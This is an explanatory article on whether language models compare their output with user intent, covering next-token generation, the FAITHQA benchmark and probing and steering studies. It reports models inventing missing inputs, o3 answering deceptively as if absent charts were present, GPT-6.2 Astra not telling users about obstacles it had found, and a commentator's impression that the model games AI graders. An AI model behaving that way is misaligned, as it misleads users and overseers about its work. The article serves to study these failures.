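# Do language models check the meaning of their output against user intent before generating it?

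## How a model produces an answer and where a check could sit

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The standard procedure for producing an answer has no step that compares the meaning of the coming answer with what the user wanted. Researchers have found partial substitutes inside the network, including, in a few experiments, a comparison between what the model was going to write and the text actually on the page. Developers can also add a check from outside, such as a written plan, a second look at a draft or a question to the user. These steps reduce errors in some conditions and fail in others, depending largely on what they can compare the answer with.

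User intent means what the user wants the answer to do, including requirements that the request implies without stating them. A single requirement is an intent constraint. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked for three explorers from Spain who had circumnavigated the globe. Its list included Ferdinand Magellan, noting that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues class the answer as factually accurate but still wrong, because it drops the requirement "from Spain". The example is debatable, because Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before his fleet completed the voyage, and a lenient reader might accept service under Spain as good enough. The second objection shows why intent is harder to check than fact, because somebody has to decide what the user meant by "from Spain".

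A factual hallucination is a false or made-up statement in an answer. An intent hallucination is an answer that drops part of the request or responds to an invented version of it, whether or not its facts are right. For example, Hao and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of an article without supplying it, and a model that summarises one anyway. A checker can find many factual hallucinations by comparing the answer with an encyclopedia, but to find an intent hallucination it also needs the request.

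### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The prompt is the sequence of tokens it receives, made up of the user's request and any instructions and earlier conversation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model gets from the prompt to the next token. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms the result, and both blocks add their output to the token's list. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The program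 draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor corresponds to one prediction by the network. Every factor is conditioned on the prompt, so the word "Spain" can influence every token of the list. But no factor scores the finished answer against the request. The procedure also only adds tokens, so when the remark about Magellan's birth appeared, his name was already in the text and the loop could not remove it.

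The left side of the equation gives the complete answer a probability, but a probable answer can still be unsuitable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from 2023, notes that the same model can be used to predict text or to generate it, but warns that "prediction and generation have different desiderata".

The network does some weighing of alternatives as it prepares a token. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a separate readout for each layer of eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions at which the eventual token already ranked first rose from 20% to 35%. The middle layers, which made up 59% of the depth on average, narrowed the candidates, and the remaining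 layers converted the top candidate into a form that the output step can read. These candidates are single next tokens. Preferring "Magellan" to "Elcano", the Spaniard who brought the fleet home, is a choice of this kind, and the network can make it either way without any check of the finished list against the request.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) note in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that the computation per token is fixed. A model therefore cannot do extra computation for a difficult token except by writing more text. Its hidden states can still carry information about later words.

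### What training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the network so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. A continuation scores well if it resembles what people write in that context. No user has made a request at this stage, so there is no intent to check the output against. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), a model in pretraining also never encounters the consequences of its own output and has no incentive to model them.

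It is tempting to blame false answers on the word-by-word procedure itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reject that explanation, since people too produce one word at a time. Their proof applies to any model that fits a distribution of text. It uses the model as a judge, which accepts a text as valid if the model gives that text more than a certain probability. The judge sits a test made up half of valid texts and half of random errors. With V for the set of valid texts, E for the set of plausible errors and δ for a measure of miscalibration, the result is:

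error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore often write wrong ones. An internal check would do little for facts like these, because the network has nothing better to check against. For the Magellan answer, the model did have something to check against, because it had the relevant fact and wrote it down.

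Grading can encourage models to guess. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Each answer was a factual hallucination and also violated the condition in the request.

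After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked its outputs. OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and trained the main model further to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

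During training, the reward model scores complete answers to a request, which is close to checking them against the user's intent. Standard generation doesn't use the reward model, so it affects answers only through what the language model learned in training. That training was enough for labellers to prefer InstructGPT's answers, but InstructGPT still failed to follow some instructions and overlooked false premises in others.

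### What a check requires

The expectation that a speaker checks meaning before speaking comes from how people speak. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 repairs that Dutch speakers made while describing patterns of coloured dots. One speaker got as far as "to the ye-" before switching to "to the orange node". Levelt proposed that speakers monitor their own speech, including the inner speech that precedes articulation, with the system they use to understand other people. They compare the message they derive with the one they intended and correct any difference. Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, report that many speakers break off around 140 milliseconds after an error begins, too early to have heard it, which favours an inner monitor. They also describe patients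 who understand others well but miss their own errors, which is hard to explain if one system does both. Levelt estimated that even healthy speakers leave roughly half of their speech errors unrepaired. Human self-monitoring explains why people expect a similar check in a machine that converses, but it is not evidence that the machine has one.

Levelt's account does help define a check, which needs a representation of the intent, a representation of the coming or drafted answer, and a comparison between the two that can change the output. In the explorers' case, a system must represent "from Spain" as a requirement and Magellan and his origin as part of the answer, and the conflict between them must be able to remove him from the list. A system can have both representations without comparing them, or compare them and still write the same answer.

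### Finding the parts inside a network

Researchers look for these parts in hidden states with two main tools, probes and steering. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Steering adds a chosen direction, which is also a list of numbers, to the hidden states to test whether this changes what the model does.

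Researchers often grade probes and other detectors of wrong answers by ROC AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. A detector that scores 0.8 ranks the pair correctly four times out of five. ROC AUC does not determine how high a score should trigger an alarm, which is a separate choice.

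The direction in a model's hidden states that best reveals a property may not be the one that best controls it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They started from the difference between the average hidden states of two classes of text, such as true and false answers. Probing worked best when they corrected that difference for the scatter within each class, while steering worked better with directions closer to the uncorrected difference. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Detecting "from Spain" in a hidden state with a probe would therefore not establish whether the network acts on it.

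Information can build up inside a network and fade before it reaches the text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the hidden states of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and asked the model whether it detected an insertion. By default, its sampled answers were denials, although its intermediate layers carried a clear detection signal that weakened in the final layers. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. So if an answer doesn't correct a problem, that does not prove the network failed to register it.

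An experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey comes closest to showing a complete internal check. They gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Instruction-trained models tend to settle on a topic for such requests before producing the first token. In some runs, the researchers wrote the opening words of the answer themselves, such as "Haggis is". They then had the model complete its answer and report whether someone else had supplied the beginning.

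To test what the model's report relied on, the researchers overwrote the information stored at the user's tokens. After the model had freely chosen a food, they replaced this information with that from a request about haggis. The model could then wrongly report that its own opening came from outside. The manipulation worked in all eight subject areas for at least one point of intervention. The reverse manipulation made the stored topic match a planted opening. Across five areas, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

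This experiment contains a stored intent, a written text and a comparison that changes what the model reports, but it falls short of the check in the title question. The stored intent was the model's own choice of topic, and nobody tested a user's requirement such as "from Spain". The overwriting worked even after the answer was complete, which indicates that the network makes the comparison only when it has to report. Without a request to report, a mismatched opening made the model less certain about its next tokens, which is not a correction. The requests were also simple, and the overwriting experiments covered a single model from 2024.

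Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar ability in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. When he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply, the model's next reply described the word as an accident. When he also inserted a representation of bread into the model's hidden states before the "bread" reply, its next reply described the word as intended. The model evidently used its earlier hidden states, not just the text, to judge whether the word was intended. Lindsey calls such abilities "highly unreliable", and here too the model made the judgement after the word was already in the text.

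### Places for a check

A check on the explorers' list could sit in four places.

| Place | What it compares | What it would do with the explorers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the network, before the first token | Hidden states about the request with hidden states about the coming answer | Discard Magellan before any name appears |
| In text written before the answer | A restatement, plan or stretch of reasoning with the request | Write down "must come from Spain" and test candidates against it |
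| On a draft, before release | The drafted answer with the request | Find Magellan in the list and replace him |
| In a question to the user | The model's reading of the request with the user's own | Ask whether sailing for Spain is enough |

Only the check inside the network happens strictly before generation. Before the first token, it can use only what the hidden states already hold about the answer. If they hold the topic but no names, the check can catch a wrong topic but will miss Magellan. A plan or a stretch of reasoning is itself generated token by token and can contain the same mistakes as the answer. A check on a draft can cover the whole answer, but it happens after generation, before delivery. A question to the user can settle what "from Spain" means, but the model still has to produce a list that fits the reply.

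## Measuring when an answer misses what the user asked

To judge whether a check helps, researchers need to know how often answers miss the request without it. Hao and colleagues built FAITHQA, a fixed set of 20,068 test requests, to measure intent hallucinations. It covers omission, where an answer drops part of the request, and misinterpretation, where it responds to an invented version.

Their definition rests on intent constraints. Write q for the request, C(q) for the set of constraints it contains and P for the model's probabilities over possible answers. A model that follows the request draws its answer y from P(· | C(q)). In an intent hallucination, the model answers as if the request had contained a different set, Ĉ(q):

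y ~ P(· | Ĉ(q)), where Ĉ(q) ≠ C(q)

For the list of explorers, C(q) includes "from Spain" but Ĉ(q) does not. When the user forgot to attach an article, Ĉ(q) includes an article that nobody supplied.

FAITHQA compares the finished answer with C(q) and treats a mismatch as evidence that the model worked from the wrong set. It does not measure that set, Ĉ(q), directly, which would require examining the inside of the network. A failed test therefore cannot distinguish a network that never represented the requirement "from Spain" from one that represented it and named Magellan anyway.

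### What the benchmark contains

The omission tests make up 5,000 of the requests: 3,000 fact questions, 1,000 stories and 1,000 poems. For the fact questions, Hao and colleagues took concepts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and had a language model write a question about each one with several conditions. One question asks for two traditional festivals that are celebrated only in England and began before the Norman Conquest of 1066. For the stories and poems, they wrote 40 constraints by hand and combined random subsets of them. A request with up to four constraints counts as easy, and one with more as hard.

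A language model screened the questions for answerability and human experts then checked them, but some doubtful ones remained. One of the paper's examples asks for a poem with exactly seven words per line, "each word ending with a different vowel (A, E, I, O, U)". No poem can satisfy this request literally, because seven words cannot each end in a different one of five vowels. The best answer would point out the problem.

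The other 15,068 requests test for misinterpretation by leaving out text the model needs. In the response-evaluation task, the model has to judge how well a response answers a query in the light of an article, but the query, the response or the article is missing. In the content-analysis task, the model has to summarise three news articles or explain how they relate to one another, but one of the articles is missing. To answer well, the model has to notice the gap and either ask for the missing text or decline the task.

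This design avoids much of the difficulty of deciding what a user meant, such as who counts as "from Spain", because anyone can check whether the prompt contains a third article.

### From constraints to a score

To grade the answers, Hao and colleagues devised CONSTRAINT SCORE, a procedure that GPT-4o carries out in these steps:

1. Check that the request comes with all the material it refers to, and ask for anything that is missing.
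2. Identify the subject, action and context of the request and break it into single constraints.
3. Sort the constraints by importance. Location, time, subject and action are mandatory. Qualifiers and quantities are important. Everything else, including exclusions, is optional.
4. Judge whether the answer meets each constraint, yes or no.
5. Divide the weight of the constraints met by the total weight and multiply by 10.

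A mandatory constraint has a weight of 3, an important one 2 and an optional one 1. Hao and colleagues chose these weights by intuition, partly to offset how often each kind occurs. Applied to the explorers' request, the rules give a result like this:

| Intent constraint | Class | Weight | Met by a list that includes Magellan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer names explorers | Mandatory (subject) | 3 | Yes |
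| They are from Spain | Mandatory (location) | 3 | No |
| They circumnavigated the globe | Mandatory (action) | 3 | Yes |
| There are three of them | Important (quantity) | 2 | Yes |

The list earns 8 out of a total weight of 11, so its score is 8 / 11 × 10 = 7.3. Hao and colleagues treat scores of 9 and above as strong adherence, 7 to 8 as partial satisfaction and lower scores as major intent hallucination. The table credits Magellan with the circumnavigation, as they do. If a judge also marked that constraint as failed because he died on the way, the score would drop to 5 / 11 × 10 = 4.5.

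The treatment of exclusions is harder to defend, because somebody who asks for a dessert without nuts would not regard "without nuts" as optional. Another FAITHQA question asks for the names of three Europeans who sailed around the world before the 18th century, excluding anyone born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o named Magellan again. Under the same rules, the subject, the European origin, the voyage and the period weigh 3 each, the number of names weighs 2 and the exclusion weighs 1. Magellan breaks only the exclusion, so the score is 14 / 15 × 10 = 9.3, which counts as strong adherence. The same mistake lowers the score by 0.7 points here and by 2.7 points in the earlier wording.

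The "perfect" rate, which Hao and colleagues define as the share of answers that score a full 10, avoids this problem because it excludes any answer that breaks even one constraint, whatever its weight.

### How often the models failed

Hao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on samples of 150 questions per category and difficulty level. The table shows the percentage of perfect answers. The figures for fact questions are averages over three subjects and two difficulty levels.

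| Model | Fact questions | Response evaluation, one input missing | Relating three articles, one missing | Summarising three articles, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama3-70B | 57 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | 46 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 29 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41 | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 23 | 22 | 11 |

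GPT-4o met every constraint in about half of the fact questions. When something was missing from the prompt, it usually attempted the task anyway. When a response-evaluation task lacked the query, models tended to judge how well the response summarised the article instead of doing the requested evaluation. When an article was missing, GPT-4o invented one in 81% to 95% of its failures, depending on the subject. Models sometimes told the user that the invented article was hypothetical, which is a milder fault because the user can then see that the article was missing.

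The average CONSTRAINT SCORE doesn't show how often answers miss part of what the user asked. GPT-4o averaged 7.6 on the summaries, within the range for partial satisfaction, although only 6% of its answers were perfect. An answer that summarises two real articles and an invented one can still meet most of the constraints on the list.

The exact rates for missing inputs are less certain than the table suggests. The paper's appendix has a breakdown by whether the query, the response or the article was missing. The breakdown is labelled as content analysis, but those three inputs belong to response evaluation. Averaged over all conditions, GPT-4o has a perfect rate of 25% in the appendix and 9% in the main results, while Mistral-7B has 2% and 23%. Every rate in the breakdown is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 answers per condition. The ranking of the models is therefore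 unreliable. In both sets of figures, though, every model failed in about two thirds of these cases or more.

In the same breakdown, GPT-4o gave perfect answers 45% of the time when the response was missing, 20% when the article was missing, and 10% when the query was missing. When only the query was missing, GPT-4o usually wrote a plausible evaluation anyway, because it still had a response to evaluate.

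### Do more constraints make the answers worse?

Hao and colleagues conclude that the perfect rate "consistently declines" as constraints increase. Their results for fact questions are more mixed. Across seven models and three subjects, the rate was lower on hard questions than on easy ones in 16 of 21 comparisons. Llama3-70B's rate rose from 48% on easy questions to 66% on hard ones for culture and from 52% to 63% for history, and GPT-4o's rose from 42% to 53% for technology.

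The hard fact questions have more constraints than the easy ones and also cover more obscure concepts, so lower scores on them could reflect missing knowledge. The stories allow a cleaner comparison because their constraints are random subsets of one list. On the stories, the perfect rate fell for all seven models, and GPT-4o dropped from 53% to 22%.

Some decline is inevitable as constraints are added, because a perfect answer must meet all of them. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will answer 66% of requests with four constraints perfectly, but only 43% of requests with eight. For the stories, the average CONSTRAINT SCORE, which gives partial credit, also fell for every model, which the arithmetic alone would not cause. This suggests that extra constraints made each one somewhat harder to meet, or that the longer lists included harder constraints.

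Whatever the cause, an answer to a request with many requirements is likely to miss at least one. The paper's examples suggest that models often choose a famous name over one that meets the requirement. In answer to the question about English festivals, GPT-4o proposed Midsummer while noting that people celebrate it widely in Scandinavia and the Baltic states. As with Magellan, the answer contained the fact that ruled it out. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that models know when they are omitting something. The remark shows at least that the fact was available to the model, but it is weak evidence that the model compared the fact with the request before choosing the name.

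### What a fact check would miss

Hao and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to check the facts in the failed answers to the fact questions. On average across subjects and difficulty levels, 47% of GPT-4o's failed answers were judged accurate, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Larger models also had lower percentages in the Llama and Claude families.

The paper concludes from this that fact-checking becomes less useful as models grow, but under its own definition, the figures suggest the opposite. If 47% of GPT-4o's failed answers were accurate, the other 53% contained factual errors that a check could catch, compared with 26% for the smaller model. The conclusion would follow if the percentages referred to failed answers with factual errors, and the paper may have mislabelled them.

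For GPT-4o, the practical result is nearly the same on either reading. About half of its failed answers were factually correct, so a system that checked only facts would miss them. But the fact check also covered whether an answer left out information the question required, so this estimate does not cleanly separate factual errors from missed intent.

### Can a model judge intent?

CONSTRAINT SCORE relies on GPT-4o's judgement both to extract the constraints and to decide whether the answer meets them. To test the results, Hao and colleagues had five paid student annotators score 1,000 answers from the omission tasks. The mean squared error against the human scores was 0.50 for CONSTRAINT SCORE and 4.72 for a plain model judge, which rated from 1 to 10 how well an answer addressed the request. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points on the ten-point scale.

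The comparison favours CONSTRAINT SCORE because the annotators followed the same procedure, breaking the request into constraints, sorting them and computing the same weighted score. The experiment shows that GPT-4o applies the procedure much as people do, but not that the scores reflect how satisfied the person who made the request was. An annotator who followed the rules would also give 9.3 to the list that broke the exclusion. Testing the scores against intent would require ratings from people who had written the requests for their own purposes. Also, none of the 1,000 answers came from the missing-input tasks.

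Hao and colleagues report that GPT-4o is 98.2% accurate at judging whether an answer satisfies a constraint, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 97.3% accurate. These small errors add up because an answer must satisfy every constraint to count as perfect. If the 98.2% holds for constraints that an answer meets, and the errors are independent, GPT-4o would wrongly fail about 13% of answers that meet all eight of a request's constraints. The judge's errors could explain some of the shortfall in the perfect rates.

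GPT-4o may also favour its own answers when grading. The researchers repeated the grading on 500 examples with Claude 3 as the judge, and the model rankings correlated at 0.93 with the original ones. This makes favouritism less of a concern, but both judges could miss the same errors.

The score is most likely to miss errors at the extraction step. If the judge drops "from Spain" when listing the constraints, it will give Magellan full marks. GPT-4o is also instructed to extract the explicit conditions in a request, so requirements that a user implies but does not state can go unscored. A user who asks for three explorers to include in a lesson for eight-year-olds presumably wants an answer that eight-year-olds can follow, even if the request doesn't say so.

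Model judges also have trouble with facts, even though they can check those against outside records. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on that model family, describes a grading model with web access that OpenAI used to find factual errors in answers. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. Such an inspection can settle who was right about a factual claim, but there is no web page to check for what a particular user meant by "from Spain".

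### Missing inputs in newer models

The FAITHQA tests included no reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Hao and colleagues left them out because they were new and expensive to run. OpenAI's own tests provide later figures for missing inputs.

For the GPT-5 report, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It classified 87% of responses from its reasoning model o3 as deceptive, meaning that o3 answered as though the chart were there. The rate for the newer gpt-5-thinking was 9%. In a test where browsing tools had stopped working, the rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. Both models reason before they answer, so having a reasoning step cannot by itself explain the improvement.

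Training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI removed important content from user requests, disabled tools or set impossible tasks, and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not do the task. The missing-chart test closely resembles these exercises. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions, the gain was much smaller, with gpt-5-thinking recognising 53% of the questions it should not have answered, compared with 44% for o3.

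Ordinary benchmarks may hide the problem, because a model can often guess the right answer without the input. The technology news site The Decoder describes tests in which researchers withheld the images from medical benchmarks. Models still reached up to 99% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it outscored the leading models and radiologists. A grader who checks only the final answer would mark many of these responses correct, even though the user asked what an X-ray showed and the model had not seen one.

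On its page for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes mistook a user's mid-task message for a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. It says Astra is better at keeping track of these and at asking when a missing detail could change the result. This is the developer's description of its own product, and it doesn't measure how often the model fails to follow constraints.

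OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, repeats the system card's phrase "known obstacles". The model had found the problem but didn't report it to the user, which is different from overlooking a gap in the prompt. It would therefore pass a test that only measures whether it detected the problem.

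Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, ten days after OpenAI published the system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match the user's intent. This is his impression from using the model and reading other users' reactions, and he gives no counts. If he is right, high scores from a model judge are least reliable for models that have learned to produce what such judges rate highly.

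## Whether the model registers the user's intent and acts on it

FAITHQA's grades cannot show whether a model that dropped a requirement had registered it. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's hidden states and its reply from the same run. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) does this for one kind of user intent in small open models.

### Reading the intent before the reply

Someone who shares something they made may want recognition or criticism. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that differ only in their opening. In one, the sender says they rarely share their work but are proud of this piece. In the other, the sender says they want blunt comments and would rather hear about flaws before publishing. Both messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The full set covers 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent.

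Kwon ran 120 such messages through Qwen2.5-3B and took the hidden state at the last position before the reply. Both messages in a pair have the same text just before that position, so any difference between their hidden states must come from what the attention blocks carried forward from the opening. Kwon then trained a probe on seven wordings of each intent and tested it on the eighth. Its accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24 of 36. A baseline that only counts words scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. In a control version where particular words gave the intent away, the probe's accuracy was perfect from the earliest layer, so the gradual rise suggests that the network has to compute the intent from the opening.

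Only the messages that invited criticism contained an instruction, so the probe might have detected just the presence of an instruction. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which both senders give one, with the first asking the model just to celebrate. Accuracy stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 in four models, although the word-counting baseline rose to 0.69. On the original messages, two models that had only been pretrained also scored 0.99, so a network doesn't need training in following instructions to distinguish these two intents.

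In a harder version, the sender doesn't state a preference but implies one by mentioning what the object is for. A birthday present for the sender's mother implies a wish for recognition, and a portfolio piece implies a wish for criticism. The probe's accuracy was 0.87 to 0.95 across six models, compared with 0.65 for the baseline. The labels rest on Kwon's own reading of the situations. Most people would probably agree with them, but some would want to hear about a flaw such as a crooked roof before giving the present.

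Presents also sound warmer than portfolios, so Kwon checked whether the probe had merely learned warmth by training it on warm messages and testing it on neutral ones. Accuracy was 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 0.75 to 0.80. The probe evidently detected something besides warmth, but part of what it used in the Llama model did not carry over between warm and neutral messages.

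### Acting on the intent

Kwon counts a reply as honouring the wish for recognition if it acknowledges the work without offering feedback. Qwen2.5-3B did so for 65% of these messages. In the rest it made offers such as "any feedback or guidance you need", although the probe could identify the sender's wish perfectly just before the reply. Kwon used a word list to score the replies. Three people, including Kwon, also labelled 60 replies without knowing how the model had produced them, and the word list agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time.

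Offering unwanted feedback is a mild failure, and a friendly reader might well add a suggestion too. The percentages measure how closely the replies follow the intent as Kwon defined it, so a real sender might have been happy with some of the replies that failed.

To test whether the information about intent can affect the reply, Kwon steered the models towards "recognition" at one layer while they wrote. In Qwen2.5-3B, a half dose raised honouring from 65% to 82% and a full dose to 98%, while larger doses made the text incoherent. The results for all six models were:

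| Model | Honours the wish for recognition by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The gap between registering and acting is clear in the first three models, where the 95% confidence intervals for the default and steered rates do not overlap. The other three had little room to improve. Size does not explain the split, because Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini are both small and had the highest default rates. The boundary between the two groups is not sharp. Qwen2.5-32B, which Kwon tested without steering and places nearer to the models without a gap, honoured the wish in 78% of its replies and gave unwanted feedback in the rest, although the probe detected the intent with an accuracy of 0.99.

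The direction that worked came from the weights of a probe at layer 30. The difference between the average hidden states for the two intents, taken at layer 24, did not work. Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite pattern for truthfulness and sentiment, where directions close to the difference of averages steered better. Kwon changed both the layer and the type of direction, so either could explain the difference.

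Any large enough push might disturb the model's habit of offering feedback, so Kwon also steered with 48 random directions of the same size and counted how many of 24 replies switched between offering feedback and withholding it. The learned direction produced a net difference of 14 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. The largest random effects were 13 and 15, so the learned direction beat every random one, but by only one reply in each model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the effect also fell from 14 to 4 when replies ran to 100 tokens, because the model acknowledged the work first and then went back to offering help.

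Steering towards recognition also suppressed criticism that the sender had explicitly requested. The share of replies offering criticism fell from 77% to 7% in one of the two smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering may have overwritten the stored intent, so that the reply followed the new version, or it may simply have discouraged feedback. Kwon shows that the steering direction is nearly at right angles to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is evidence against the second explanation, but it is weakened by the noisy estimate used to find the feedback direction.

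The result also doesn't hold for every kind of intent. Kwon compared people who wanted support with a difficulty and people who wanted help solving it, again without stating the preference. Probes distinguished the two groups with an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for the word counter, but the models' replies hardly differed. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, offered solutions to 10% of the people who wanted support and 15% of those who wanted help solving the problem. In the two models where Kwon ran the control, some random directions changed the replies more than the learned one did, so there is no evidence that the information the probes found controlled the replies.

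### At which layer the intent affects the reply

Kwon also compared the layers where a probe can read the intent with the layers where steering can change the reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe is perfect at layer 24, but steering there leaves honouring at 67%, about the same as without steering. Steering at layer 28 raises honouring to 100%. When Kwon converted the hidden states at each layer into words, words that open a reply with an acknowledgement also became prominent at layer 28. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same order over a shorter distance. The probe reaches 0.99 by layer 10, and steering has a clear effect from layer 14.

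Steering often becomes effective only after a probe has reached its peak, so the same delay might appear for information that the model uses well. The delay therefore doesn't establish that the intent gets lost between those layers. Kwon acknowledges this and did not run the comparison that would settle the question. No single part of the network seems to be responsible, since switching off late attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) one at a time improved at most one reply in sixteen.

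### Telling the model to consider the intent

An instruction added to the prompt can do almost as much as steering. When Kwon stated the sender's intent in the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B gave the recognition the sender wanted 93% of the time, and combining the statement with steering raised this to 100%. The hidden states already contained information about the intent, but stating it gave it more influence on the reply.

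A vaguer instruction had the opposite effect. When told to "consider what this person is looking for", the model honoured the sender's wish only 45% of the time, down from 65%. Kwon's explanation is that the model treats the instruction as permission to help, and that it helps by giving feedback. The size of the drop is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly (33–58% and 53–77%) and the test covered only one small model. Still, the result suggests that a general reminder about intent may not work as a check. The explicit statement worked because somebody had already determined what the sender wanted.

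The main messages in these experiments follow templates. Kwon, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, also wrote 23 freer messages, such as one from a person who had just run their first 5 kilometres without stopping. The probe classified all 23 correctly, and steering raised honouring from 62% to 100%. The templates are therefore less likely to have caused the effect, but Kwon wrote both sets, and real users often want recognition and advice at once.

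### Predicting whether the model will follow an instruction

A model can represent what the user wants without representing whether its reply will follow the instruction. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) used probes on the model's hidden states before the reply to predict whether it would comply. The ROC AUC was 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks that were new to the probe, but fell to near chance on new types of instruction. A general signal of compliance should have carried over to the new types, so the probes had probably learned clues specific to each type.

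Heo and colleagues found that steering the model along the direction they had identified raised the success rate by only a few percentage points. They also found that the direction depended more on how the prompt was phrased than on how difficult the task was. The probe may therefore partly detect wordings that the model handles badly, which is useful for predicting failure but doesn't involve the model examining its answer before generating it.

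In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained similar scores with a probe on the last token of the prompt, 0.76 for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When they asked the models to rate their own chances of following the prompt, the ratings scored only 0.55 and 0.52, so the models' stated confidence reflected little of the information in their hidden states. They call the probes "far from being a reliable predictor", although they trained them on only 400 prompts and more might help. A second study by Heo et al. (2025), *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, also found that hidden states improve such estimates somewhat but remain inadequate in complex cases.

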